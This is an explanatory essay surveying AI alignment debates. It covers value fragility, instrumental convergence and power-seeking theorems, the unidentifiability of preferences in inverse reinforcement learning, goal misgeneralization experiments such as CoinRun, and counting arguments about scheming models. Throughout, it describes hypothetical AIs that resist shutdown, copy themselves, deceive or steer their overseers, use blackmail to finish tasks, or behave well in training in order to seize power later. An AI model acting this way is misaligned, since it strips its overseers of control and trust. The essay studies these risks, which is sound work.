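The economist Robin Hanson objects that this argument would also apply to human descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he reads Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that how a mind came about is a poor guide to what it will want later, and that minds that feel joy or embody value are rare. Natural selection and culture will change human descendants too, he argues, so by the same reasoning people should expect those descendants to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker than themselves, and should try to prevent them from existing.

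Some of Hanson's acquaintances reply that AI will change faster. Hanson does not see why calendar time should matter rather than how much the creatures experience. Others say that human desires are harder to reshape, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable too. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and that people must exert all their influence at the start. People might have a long period in which to see how AI systems behave and reward or discourage that behavior.

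A commenter on the essay answers with an analogy. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint would ruin it. But engineers who know what an engine is for can change its design and keep it running. Similarly, the commenter argues, people who value joy can raise children, or build machines, that value it too.

This answers Hanson only if human descendants change more like the engineer's engine than like the random one. There is some reason to think they do, since children have brains built like their parents' and grow up among people who already hold the values in question. But no one oversees how a culture drifts over a thousand years. Hanson's objection works against the view that all change is fatal, but it doesn't settle how much of human value a given training method passes on to an AI.

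According to Carlsmith, the standard arguments for fragility would also apply to small differences in values between two living people, or between one person's values now and in 20 years. Anyone who accepts this implication should worry about powerful humans as well as AIs. Otherwise, they need to explain why AI is a special case. One possible explanation is that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

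Carlsmith is not convinced that today's models fall far outside the human range, at least in their personas, the characters they can simulate. Some personas may be closer to certain ideals of virtue than many people are. If reflection would bring different people's values together, it matters whether it would also bring an AI's values to the same place.

### Strange minds and empty futures

Soares expects the default outcome to be a universe in which nobody has any fun. A future without human values might still be good for whoever lives in it, and Soares would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the universe and had their own kind of fun, even if no human could understand it.

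Soares imagines an AI that takes the stars apart to stage puppet shows, because training happened to leave it with drives that such shows satisfy. The shows are elaborate and no two are alike, but they have no audience and the AI itself feels nothing, so a complex goal isn't necessarily a valuable one. An AI also wouldn't automatically wish other minds well. In another of Soares's stories, humans greet an alien ant queen as a fellow conscious being and learn that she would like to kill them for their resources. She doesn't share their goodwill toward strange creatures, which is a human value.

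The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that an AI would not have such goodwill automatically, but disputes that it would have so little that it would kill everyone. He argues that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI with the same faint concern might leave humanity a trillionth of the universe's resources, which would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a string of evolutionary accidents that training would not repeat. Soares adds that carelessly fulfilling a weaker creature's wishes could ruin the creature. Christiano finds neither reply convincing, and answers Soares that someone who sees that their help is unwelcome can try another way.

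This disagreement is about how much a mind must care about others, and how precisely right that care must be. The theorem about omitted attributes has some bearing on it. In the city example, where returns diminish, giving water even a small weight kept the result tolerable, so giving human wishes a small weight might do the same. Christiano is not very reassured, though, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

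### Why different goals can lead to the same means

If a proxy starts to do harm, people could change it or stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having the system leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, and having people regularly replace the proxy with a better one. In their model, combining the two eventually leads to the best possible state. Neth points out that this requires people to measure everything that matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. A cruder remedy is to watch whether life is getting better or worse and switch the system off when life gets worse, but this works only if the system lets people switch it off.

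In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goal-driven systems would not let people turn them off. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programs these tendencies in. They arise because the robot cannot win games while it is off, and more computers would help it play better.

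Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* as instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. His list has five of them:

- survival, because a system that no longer exists can do nothing for its goal;
- keeping its present goal, as in Häggström's example of the paperclip maximizer;
- greater intelligence;
- better technology;
- more resources.

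Both copies of the drainage program in the earlier example have a use for the pump, although they would run it in opposite directions. If the claim is true, a system has a reason to compete with people for resources and to keep them from correcting it, whether its goal is slightly or badly wrong. It could therefore do harm long before it built the strange world its goal would lead to.

According to Clark, even a goal that correctly includes human welfare may not solve this problem. Killing people would defeat such a goal, but steering or deceiving the few people who can override the system would do little harm to the welfare of billions. Clark assumes that the system treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. A system that was unsure of its goal, or expected to make mistakes, could have a reason to keep its overseers in charge.

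### How far the mathematics supports it

The simplest formal argument is based on counting outcomes. Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best meets its goal, staying on is better in three cases out of four. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep many options open.

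Such theorems concern most goals rather than the goals that training produces. Tarsney adds that they make fairly specific assumptions, for example that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over time. The philosopher David Thorstad denies that the theorems give much support to fears of catastrophe.

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, examined the idea in 2024 by considering an agent with randomly chosen desires. Clark reports that Gallow finds only biases, which are weaker than Bostrom's wording might suggest, and that their strength depends on how the desires are chosen. Gallow finds one bias toward keeping the same desires and another toward choices that leave more options for later. Gallow finds no bias toward survival, and would give no better than even odds that the agent acts to preserve itself.

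Clark's answer does not rely on random desires. If a goal takes the system a year of work, a shutdown after six months leaves the goal less well achieved, whatever it is. Clark concedes that this shows only that the system has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not how strong the incentive is or whether the system would act on it.

Tarsney asks which part of the claim holds up despite such criticism. In this model, each position an agent could reach offers a set of gambles over final outcomes, and the agent has more power in positions that offer more gambles. The agent's random goals favor no outcome in advance. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. If the larger set also extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk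 to get it.

Survival fits this pattern if we assume that a living agent can always bring about the same outcome as its death by doing nothing. Death then leaves only that outcome available, while survival leaves that outcome and others. Tarsney derives a bias toward survival from this. The assumption is an idealization, and without it the outcomes available to a living agent no longer include the one that would follow its death.

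In real choices, one position seldom offers every option the other does and more, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals would prefer. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

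An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the first position, where it can rule the disaster out, to the second, where the disaster has a one-in-six chance of happening. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is one half there instead of one third. We therefore can't say which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts behavior, without knowing something about what the agent wants.

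The uncertainty shrinks when an agent could gain a great deal of power. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome it likes can achieve almost any goal more easily. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Even then, an agent might not seek that power if doing so had serious downsides or if it was already very likely to achieve its goals. Tarsney also allows that training might give an agent an aversion to seeking power.

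One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will each happily accept any topping another suggests, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict begins when they want different things and will not compromise. An AI's pursuit of power therefore threatens people most if its goals differ from theirs.

If future AI systems instead have many rivals, as people do now, perhaps none of them will have a realistic chance of near-absolute power. Seeking more power would then be risky and would rule out some other things worth having, such as a quiet life. Instrumental convergence would then be a much weaker guide to what an AI with unknown goals is likely to do.

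## Learning what people want without a model of how they think

The city in the earlier example ran short of water because nobody had found a way to score it. Designers could try to avoid such gaps by having the machine learn what people value from what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes building AI this way. The machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences are, and human behavior would be its ultimate source of information about them.

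The proposal extends inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out which reward could explain a person's behavior. "Reward" here means how much the person values what happens. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behavior that earns it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for the inverse problem and assumed that the observed behavior was optimal.

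Real people sometimes pick the worse option, so later work typically assumes that they are noisily rational:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73 mornings out of 100 and the bus on the other 27. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so with β = 1 the train is worth about 1 more to the commuter than the bus. A machine planning the commuter's travel would book the train.

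But perhaps the commuter has misread the timetable, thinks the bus runs only about one day in four, and always takes it on those days. The same 100 mornings would then show a strong preference for the bus. Changing only the assumption about how the commuter chooses reverses the conclusion about what the commuter values.

In Russell's version, which he calls an assistance game, the person knows about the machine and may act in ways that teach it. That gives the machine better evidence, but it still has to assume something about how the person's actions relate to what the person wants.

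### One blunder, several motives

If a chess player pushes a pawn and the opponent replies with checkmate, almost anyone watching would conclude that the player wanted to win and missed the threat. But this conclusion is hard to justify from the player's behavior alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns any reward function into behavior, and contains all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

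*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only the person's behavior, π, and must infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. This is one equation with two unknowns, and for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behavior. To show how bad the problem is, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any behavior. Let *R* give 1 point for doing exactly what the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else.

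- **A rational planner with reward *R*.** The player wanted to make exactly these moves, including the pawn push, and made them.
- **An anti-rational planner with reward −*R*.** This planner always picks the option that the player values least. The player hated every one of these moves and made them all.
- **An indifferent planner with no reward.** The player would make these moves whatever the reward was, and wants nothing.

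They also take the sensible explanation and reverse both its parts. In this version, the player wants to lose but chooses moves that work against that goal, and so plays for a win with the usual short-sightedness, which makes the checkmate a lucky accident.

All these explanations predict every move the player will ever make, so watching a million more games would not help. But they give very different instructions to a machine that is trying to help:

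| Planner | What the player wants | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | To win | Warn about the checkmate |
| Rational | To make exactly these moves | Leave the player alone |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly these moves | Get the player to move anything else |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Short-sighted and backwards | To lose | Suggest quicker ways to lose |

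*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers general relativity and a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. It makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The same kind of choice does matter for preferences, because a machine acts on them as well as using them to make predictions.

The possible damage is large. Regret is the difference between the most reward a machine could have obtained for someone and the reward it did obtain. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the machine does, at least one of them gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible.

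### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

The obvious response is that most of these explanations are silly, and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, or *K*. Their argument has three steps:

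1. Take the true pair, (*p*, *R*). A program that contains both can compute π by applying the planner to the reward.
2. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. For the indifferent planner, the code only has to ignore the reward and do whatever π does.
3. The absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one: *K*(indifferent planner, no reward) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant that is the same for every person.

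The backwards pair differs from the true one by only two minus signs, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it contains information that behavior lacks. In one experiment on anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of such a buyer has to separate how much they like the item from the effect of the bias, but their behavior reveals only the price they would pay. People from different cultures also explain the same actions differently, and one person may change their mind about which of two choices was rational. This argument is a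 conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of the "true" pair, and finding one would come close to solving the whole problem.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair, so the result holds only for a "reasonable" language, in which the extra code is short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong gives a plainer account in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, and an introductory note there cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to the ways machine learning favors simple models in practice.

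A commenter on that essay objects that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. Suppose someone picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. Assuming that they preferred the sandwich rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. Armstrong agrees that such assumptions exclude all the absurd pairs in the essay. But a great many wrong pairs remain that are simpler than the true one, and he thinks excluding them all would amount to writing out human values by hand. The commenter replies that a large set of ordinary examples would at least make harmful explanations much rarer. Neither has shown how many examples it would take, and the answer matters more for a system that will optimize hard for whatever reward it infers.

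Looking inside a person's head might help us learn what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets as if he has it, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think the odds favor her, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This works only if we know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a program with labeled variables.

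People do manage to judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation. They call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as choosing well. A machine could still learn human values, but only if someone supplied such assumptions or it got them from a source other than human behavior.

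### How far a small error carries

Any assumption that designers supply about how people choose will be slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slight error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the values inferred with it. Two groups of researchers have reached quite different answers.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) worked out which errors a model of the person can contain without leading to faulty inferences. That analysis could not distinguish small errors in the inferred reward from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measured the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1,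 where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

They find that a wrong value for β does no harm. But if the learner is wrong by any amount about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about how the person's actions affect the world, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

For example, someone can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way. The learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value now. Under that assumption, adding 90 to the reward for entering the café and subtracting 100 from the reward for the walk home from there cancel out, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. The learner therefore could not tell from any behavior whether these changes belong in the reward. But if the person's real rate is 0.95, the changes make the stop worse by 5. If the stop was worth 1 to this person,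 a machine that used the altered reward with the correct rate would steer them away from a café they like. Even if the real rate were 0.901, large enough changes would have the same effect.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins by proving that, when actions can vary continuously, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model of it while the inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. But the proof relies on the person being biased at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

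Their more hopeful theorem excludes such cases. It assumes, roughly, that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn back to an option they had come to like less. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between real and assumed behavior

Divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and *c* is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so work on better models of people is worthwhile.

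Hong and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from this flawed flying. Its estimate improved as the researchers changed its model of the pilot from one that flew almost perfectly to one closer to the real players, and small errors in the model never caused very large errors in the estimate.

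The two groups disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much the learner doesn't know. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was one number, the pad's horizontal position. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the model of the person were right, which rules out the trick in the café example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. But their own result is about the worst case, where a single contrived pair of rewards can break the guarantee. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might restore it, as long as the true reward is still among them.

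Inverse reinforcement learning therefore looks most trustworthy when designers already know roughly what a person could want, as in chess, where players nearly always want to win. MIT News describes a method that models how long people plan before acting. Its model of chess players matched measures of their skill and predicted their next moves at least as well as a popular alternative. Human values as a whole can't be narrowed to so few possibilities.

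### What language models change

Before today's language models, understanding people looked like a central difficulty for this approach. Quanta Magazine (2020) observed that Russell's plan depends on machines understanding what people truly prefer, something people have long tried to work out for themselves. Armstrong told the commenter who gave the knife example that nobody had spelled out the necessary assumptions in nearly enough detail.

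Language models learned many of those assumptions without anyone spelling them out. Human text is full of remarks like "she didn't see the mate", which attribute both a wish and a mistake. A model that predicts such remarks well has learned much of what people take for granted when they interpret one another. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a designer who uses the model's answers still has to assume that what people write about motives is mostly right. That assumption is far easier to supply than a complete theory of human error.

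In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on similar grounds that specifying human values had proved easier than many people concerned about AI risk had expected. They had wanted a function that takes a description of an outcome and judges how good that outcome is by human standards. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already do this fairly well for ordinary outcomes, and designers could get these judgments by asking it.

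That success may not extend to outcomes that no person has considered. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want. In one story, a council debates what ants would prefer if they understood human science, and decides that some would like to travel near the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council has many theories of how to interpret ants but no way to ask them, and Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer. A superintelligence might be in the same position with people, and predicting what people would say would not help if they have no concepts for the options.

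People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism reply to Barnett differently. They say they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but doubted that it would care about them. They argue that learning corrects false beliefs almost automatically, because a system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about other things too. But a system can be indifferent to human welfare and still make accurate predictions in astrophysics, so nothing comparable corrects its indifference.

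Critics answer that developers decide what training corrects. If half of the training examples score a system's conduct, training will penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs. The pessimists reply that a system with some other goal could learn that good conduct earns a high score, and would then behave as well in training as one that valued good conduct for its own sake.

Both accounts of this history are partly right. Getting AI to understand people was a hard part of Armstrong and Russell's program, and progress on it has been much faster than their work suggested. But the pessimists worried mainly about what an AI would be motivated to do, and Barnett's evidence doesn't address that.

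The two claims also lead to different predictions. If Barnett is right, models should keep getting better at judging unfamiliar cases as thoughtful people would, and fewer failures should come from values designers forgot to include. A language model asked to score the city's budget would probably notice that almost nothing was left for water. If the pessimists are right, models will sometimes act against judgments they can state clearly, and improving those judgments will not be enough to prevent this. For example, a model might condemn blackmail in every test question and still use it to finish a task.

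Both predictions could come true. The pessimists' claim would look weaker if models' conduct reliably improved along with their judgment, including when doing the right thing meant a model failing at its task and it had no reason to expect anyone to check. Even then, observers would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with the machine in place of the chess player, because its good behavior, like the bookkeeper's honest accounts, would fit more than one motive.

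## How training can settle on a goal nobody chose

Training rewards a system only for what it does, so if two goals lead to the same behavior in every training situation, the reward cannot favor one over the other. Designers can reward exactly the right behavior and still get a system with the wrong goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

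The city's budget program failed because its designers left water out of the objective. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is correct, but training leaves out some situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same ways of behaving are best for both across everything training includes. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective in situations outside training. The proof does not establish which objective the agent will end up with.

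### The coin that moved

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded their agents only for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted the agents to do. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

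*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a crude program that just ran and jumped to the right, which often succeeded because the coin was in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They scored the runs differently from Langosco's group, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from the original experiment. The paper also promotes a remedy, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. The algorithm works out two rewards that would both explain the training data, and a person chooses the right one from a picture of each. With that one answer, the agent got the coin 71.70 percent of the time.

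An easier remedy is to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and more variation helped further. But a few counterexamples are not always enough. In another of their games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

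Rare counterexamples may have little effect because ordinary training maximizes average reward. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1 percent of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that training on a fixed mix of situations can lead to the wrong goal. It proposes training the agent to reduce its largest shortfall from the best possible result, so that a rare failure counts heavily. The method gave promising results, but current versions do not prevent goal misgeneralization in every case, and it can't help with situations the designers had no way of generating.

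Training left different proxies for the coin in the two parts of the CoinRun agent, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent ran straight through and kept going right, away from the place its own critic rated highest. Reaching the end of the level therefore does not quite describe the agent's goal.

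Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce proxy goals that are easier to learn than the intended goal, or that the agent can achieve more often. They rewarded one agent only for opening chests, which required keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

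### Following a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose, whereas the CoinRun researchers set out to produce theirs. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which changed between episodes, and it gained or lost points for each sphere it visited. In training, it sometimes had a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the route, and repeat it alone.

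Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and repeatedly lost points, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But in training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order had produced the same behavior.

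When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. This is also a failure to generalize, but it is much less worrying because a confused agent usually does little harm, while an agent that has kept its skills can do much more.

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization happens even with a correct reward, but they give little indication of how often. Shah and colleagues point out that many of their examples were designed to show it, and they call for studies that vary the fixed features of training one at a time and count how many cause problems.

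### The same ambiguity in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment much like CoinRun, but in text. The right answer to every multiple-choice question in training was option A. Every label was correct, but the model learned to choose by position. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes another experiment, in which harmful and harmless requests differed in writing style, and the models learned to judge requests by style instead of harm. A model like that could refuse every harmful request in a formally worded safety test and then comply with one that contains typos.

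In both cases, the researchers planted the shortcut. A study at Anthropic instead examined what decides between two goals when the training examples fit both equally well. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a team led by Chloe Li first gave two identical models different documents about the values behind preferences in cheese, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One set of documents presented these preferences as part of a pro-American outlook. The team then trained both models on exactly the same statements of these preferences.

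The models learned different values from the same cheese examples, at least partly because of what they had read earlier. The one that had read the pro-American documents went on to endorse more pro-American positions in economics and culture, and each model applied its own value to subjects that the cheese training never mentioned, including art and transportation.

Such effects may not last through the rest of training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model similar to o4-mini that was trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it did not extend to more realistic tests. Documents used early in training can affect how a model interprets ambiguous examples later, but a long stretch of reinforcement learning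 may change that interpretation.

### Evolution and its sweet tooth

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of this kind of failure is the human species. In their book, two aliens watch human ancestors and try to predict what people will want. Natural selection favors whatever gets more copies of an organism's genes into later generations, so one alien expects people to care about exactly that, eating only what nourishes them and having sex only to have children. The other expects people to have drives that merely accompanied reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as a liking for tasty food. The second alien is right, since people now enjoy sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and use contraception. The *IABIED Book Review* stresses that they kept doing so after learning what evolution "selected" them for.

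The analogy with evolution gives good reason to think that a powerful selection process can produce minds whose goals differ from what it selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, concluding that an AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly incompatible with human ones. The analogy supports this only if AI training resembles evolution in the respects that made evolution's results stray so far from what it selected for, and critics have found several in which it doesn't.

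One difference between evolution and training is that no early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make anyone want it. It could work only with drives such as hunger, lust and affection. A language model has learned what people mean by "honest" and "helpful" before developers start to reward it for being either, so training can at least attach its motives to the right concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people did eventually acquire the concept of fitness and stayed indifferent to it. But people already had their other drives by then, whereas a language model learns the concept first, and the order may well matter. Still, this difference doesn't show that training will use a concept just because the model has it. The agent that kept following its partner into penalties had the relevant information and didn't use it.

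Three founders of the company Mechanize attack the analogy from another side. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think it is more like the learning that goes on within one human lifetime, and this kind of learning is fairly predictable: a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers and aims to automate all work, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay opens by acknowledging critics who say that the company's work will destroy the world. (Barnett is the same researcher who argued in 2023 that specifying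 human values had proved easier than expected.)

S.K., who replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong, offers extramarital sex as a counterexample, since societies have condemned it for centuries without stopping it. Upbringing can evidently teach people what to condemn more reliably than what to want. The comparison is also weak because a child's upbringing works on a brain that evolution has already supplied with social drives, so its success doesn't guarantee that the same lessons would work on a network without them.

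In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano objects that nobody was steering evolution. Developers can examine the system they have and change its training, so he considers animal breeding a better analogy. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite plausibly show both traits across the range of current human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them ran the breeding program carefully, it might keep working until far beyond human ability. Dogs provide some support for this, since breeders have shaped their temperament as well as their size. But they also show the limits of breeding, since a border collie with no sheep will often try to herd children, which nobody bred it to do.

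Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on inspection and correction. They say developers can test these methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which also can't take over the world, and they expect many intermediate systems whose faults people can find and fix.

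A gradual increase in power helps only if the faults appear early. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level, and gradually adding harder levels of that kind would not have exposed its fault. The corresponding worry about general AI is that a system could have an unintended goal that changes its behavior only when it has real power over its overseers. Intermediate systems will have some power in some settings, so they should provide some evidence. Whether that evidence will be enough depends on how closely a small opportunity to misbehave resembles a large one.

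### Four thousand rules that fit

Some writers use the counting argument, which does not rely on evolution. They argue that far more unintended goals than intended ones fit any set of training data, so training will probably produce an unintended one. A small example shows both the argument's appeal and its main weakness.

A program controls the barrier at a factory gate. It receives five yes-or-no facts about each arrival: whether the driver has a permit, whether the fire alarm is ringing, whether it is dark, whether it is raining, and whether the vehicle is a truck. These facts can combine in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways. The designers want the barrier to open for drivers with a permit, unless the alarm is ringing.

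Training covers 20 of the 32 combinations: all 16 in which the alarm is silent, and 4 in which it is ringing and the driver has no permit. The program gets all 20 right, but training doesn't test its answers for the other 12. Each of those answers could go either way, so 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 different rules fit the training data, and only one of them is the rule the designers intended. If each rule is equally likely, the program has about a 0.02 percent chance of learning the intended one.

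A program that picked one of the 4,096 rules at random would, on average, be wrong in half of the unseen combinations. Trained networks usually do far better on new examples, so training must favor some rules over others. Suppose it favors rules that depend on few facts. Of the 4,096, exactly two depend on no more than two facts: "open for a permit" and "open for a permit unless the alarm is ringing".

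| How training chooses among the rules that fit | Chance of the intended rule |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 are equally likely | 1 in 4,096 |
| Only rules that use at most two facts, equally likely | 1 in 2 |
| Always the rule that uses the fewest facts | 0 |

The data and the count of 4,096 are the same in every row. In the last row, the program lets trucks drive into a burning factory. But if the designers had wanted to admit permit holders at all times, the same preference for few facts would have given them the right program. Nobody can tell from the count whether the outcome will be safe or dangerous without knowing which rules training favors.

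Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies the argument to schemers, models that behave well in training because they expect this to help them gain power later. A great many goals would give a model that reason to behave well, but comparatively few would make it behave well for other reasons. Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument, which he calls "hazy" and which doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. In this version, the possibility of a schemer deserves real weight because there are so many ways to end up with one, unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. One reason Carlsmith mentions is that a schemer has to keep working out how good behavior serves its hidden aim, and training might favor a model that skips this step. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers used the methods of the time to train models that pursue goals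 and understand their own situation.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks almost always fail on new data, because far more functions fit only the training data than fit both. They put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that a sensible count would be over the settings of a network's parameters, or over programs weighted by their simplicity, rather than over functions, and would not imply that networks fail.

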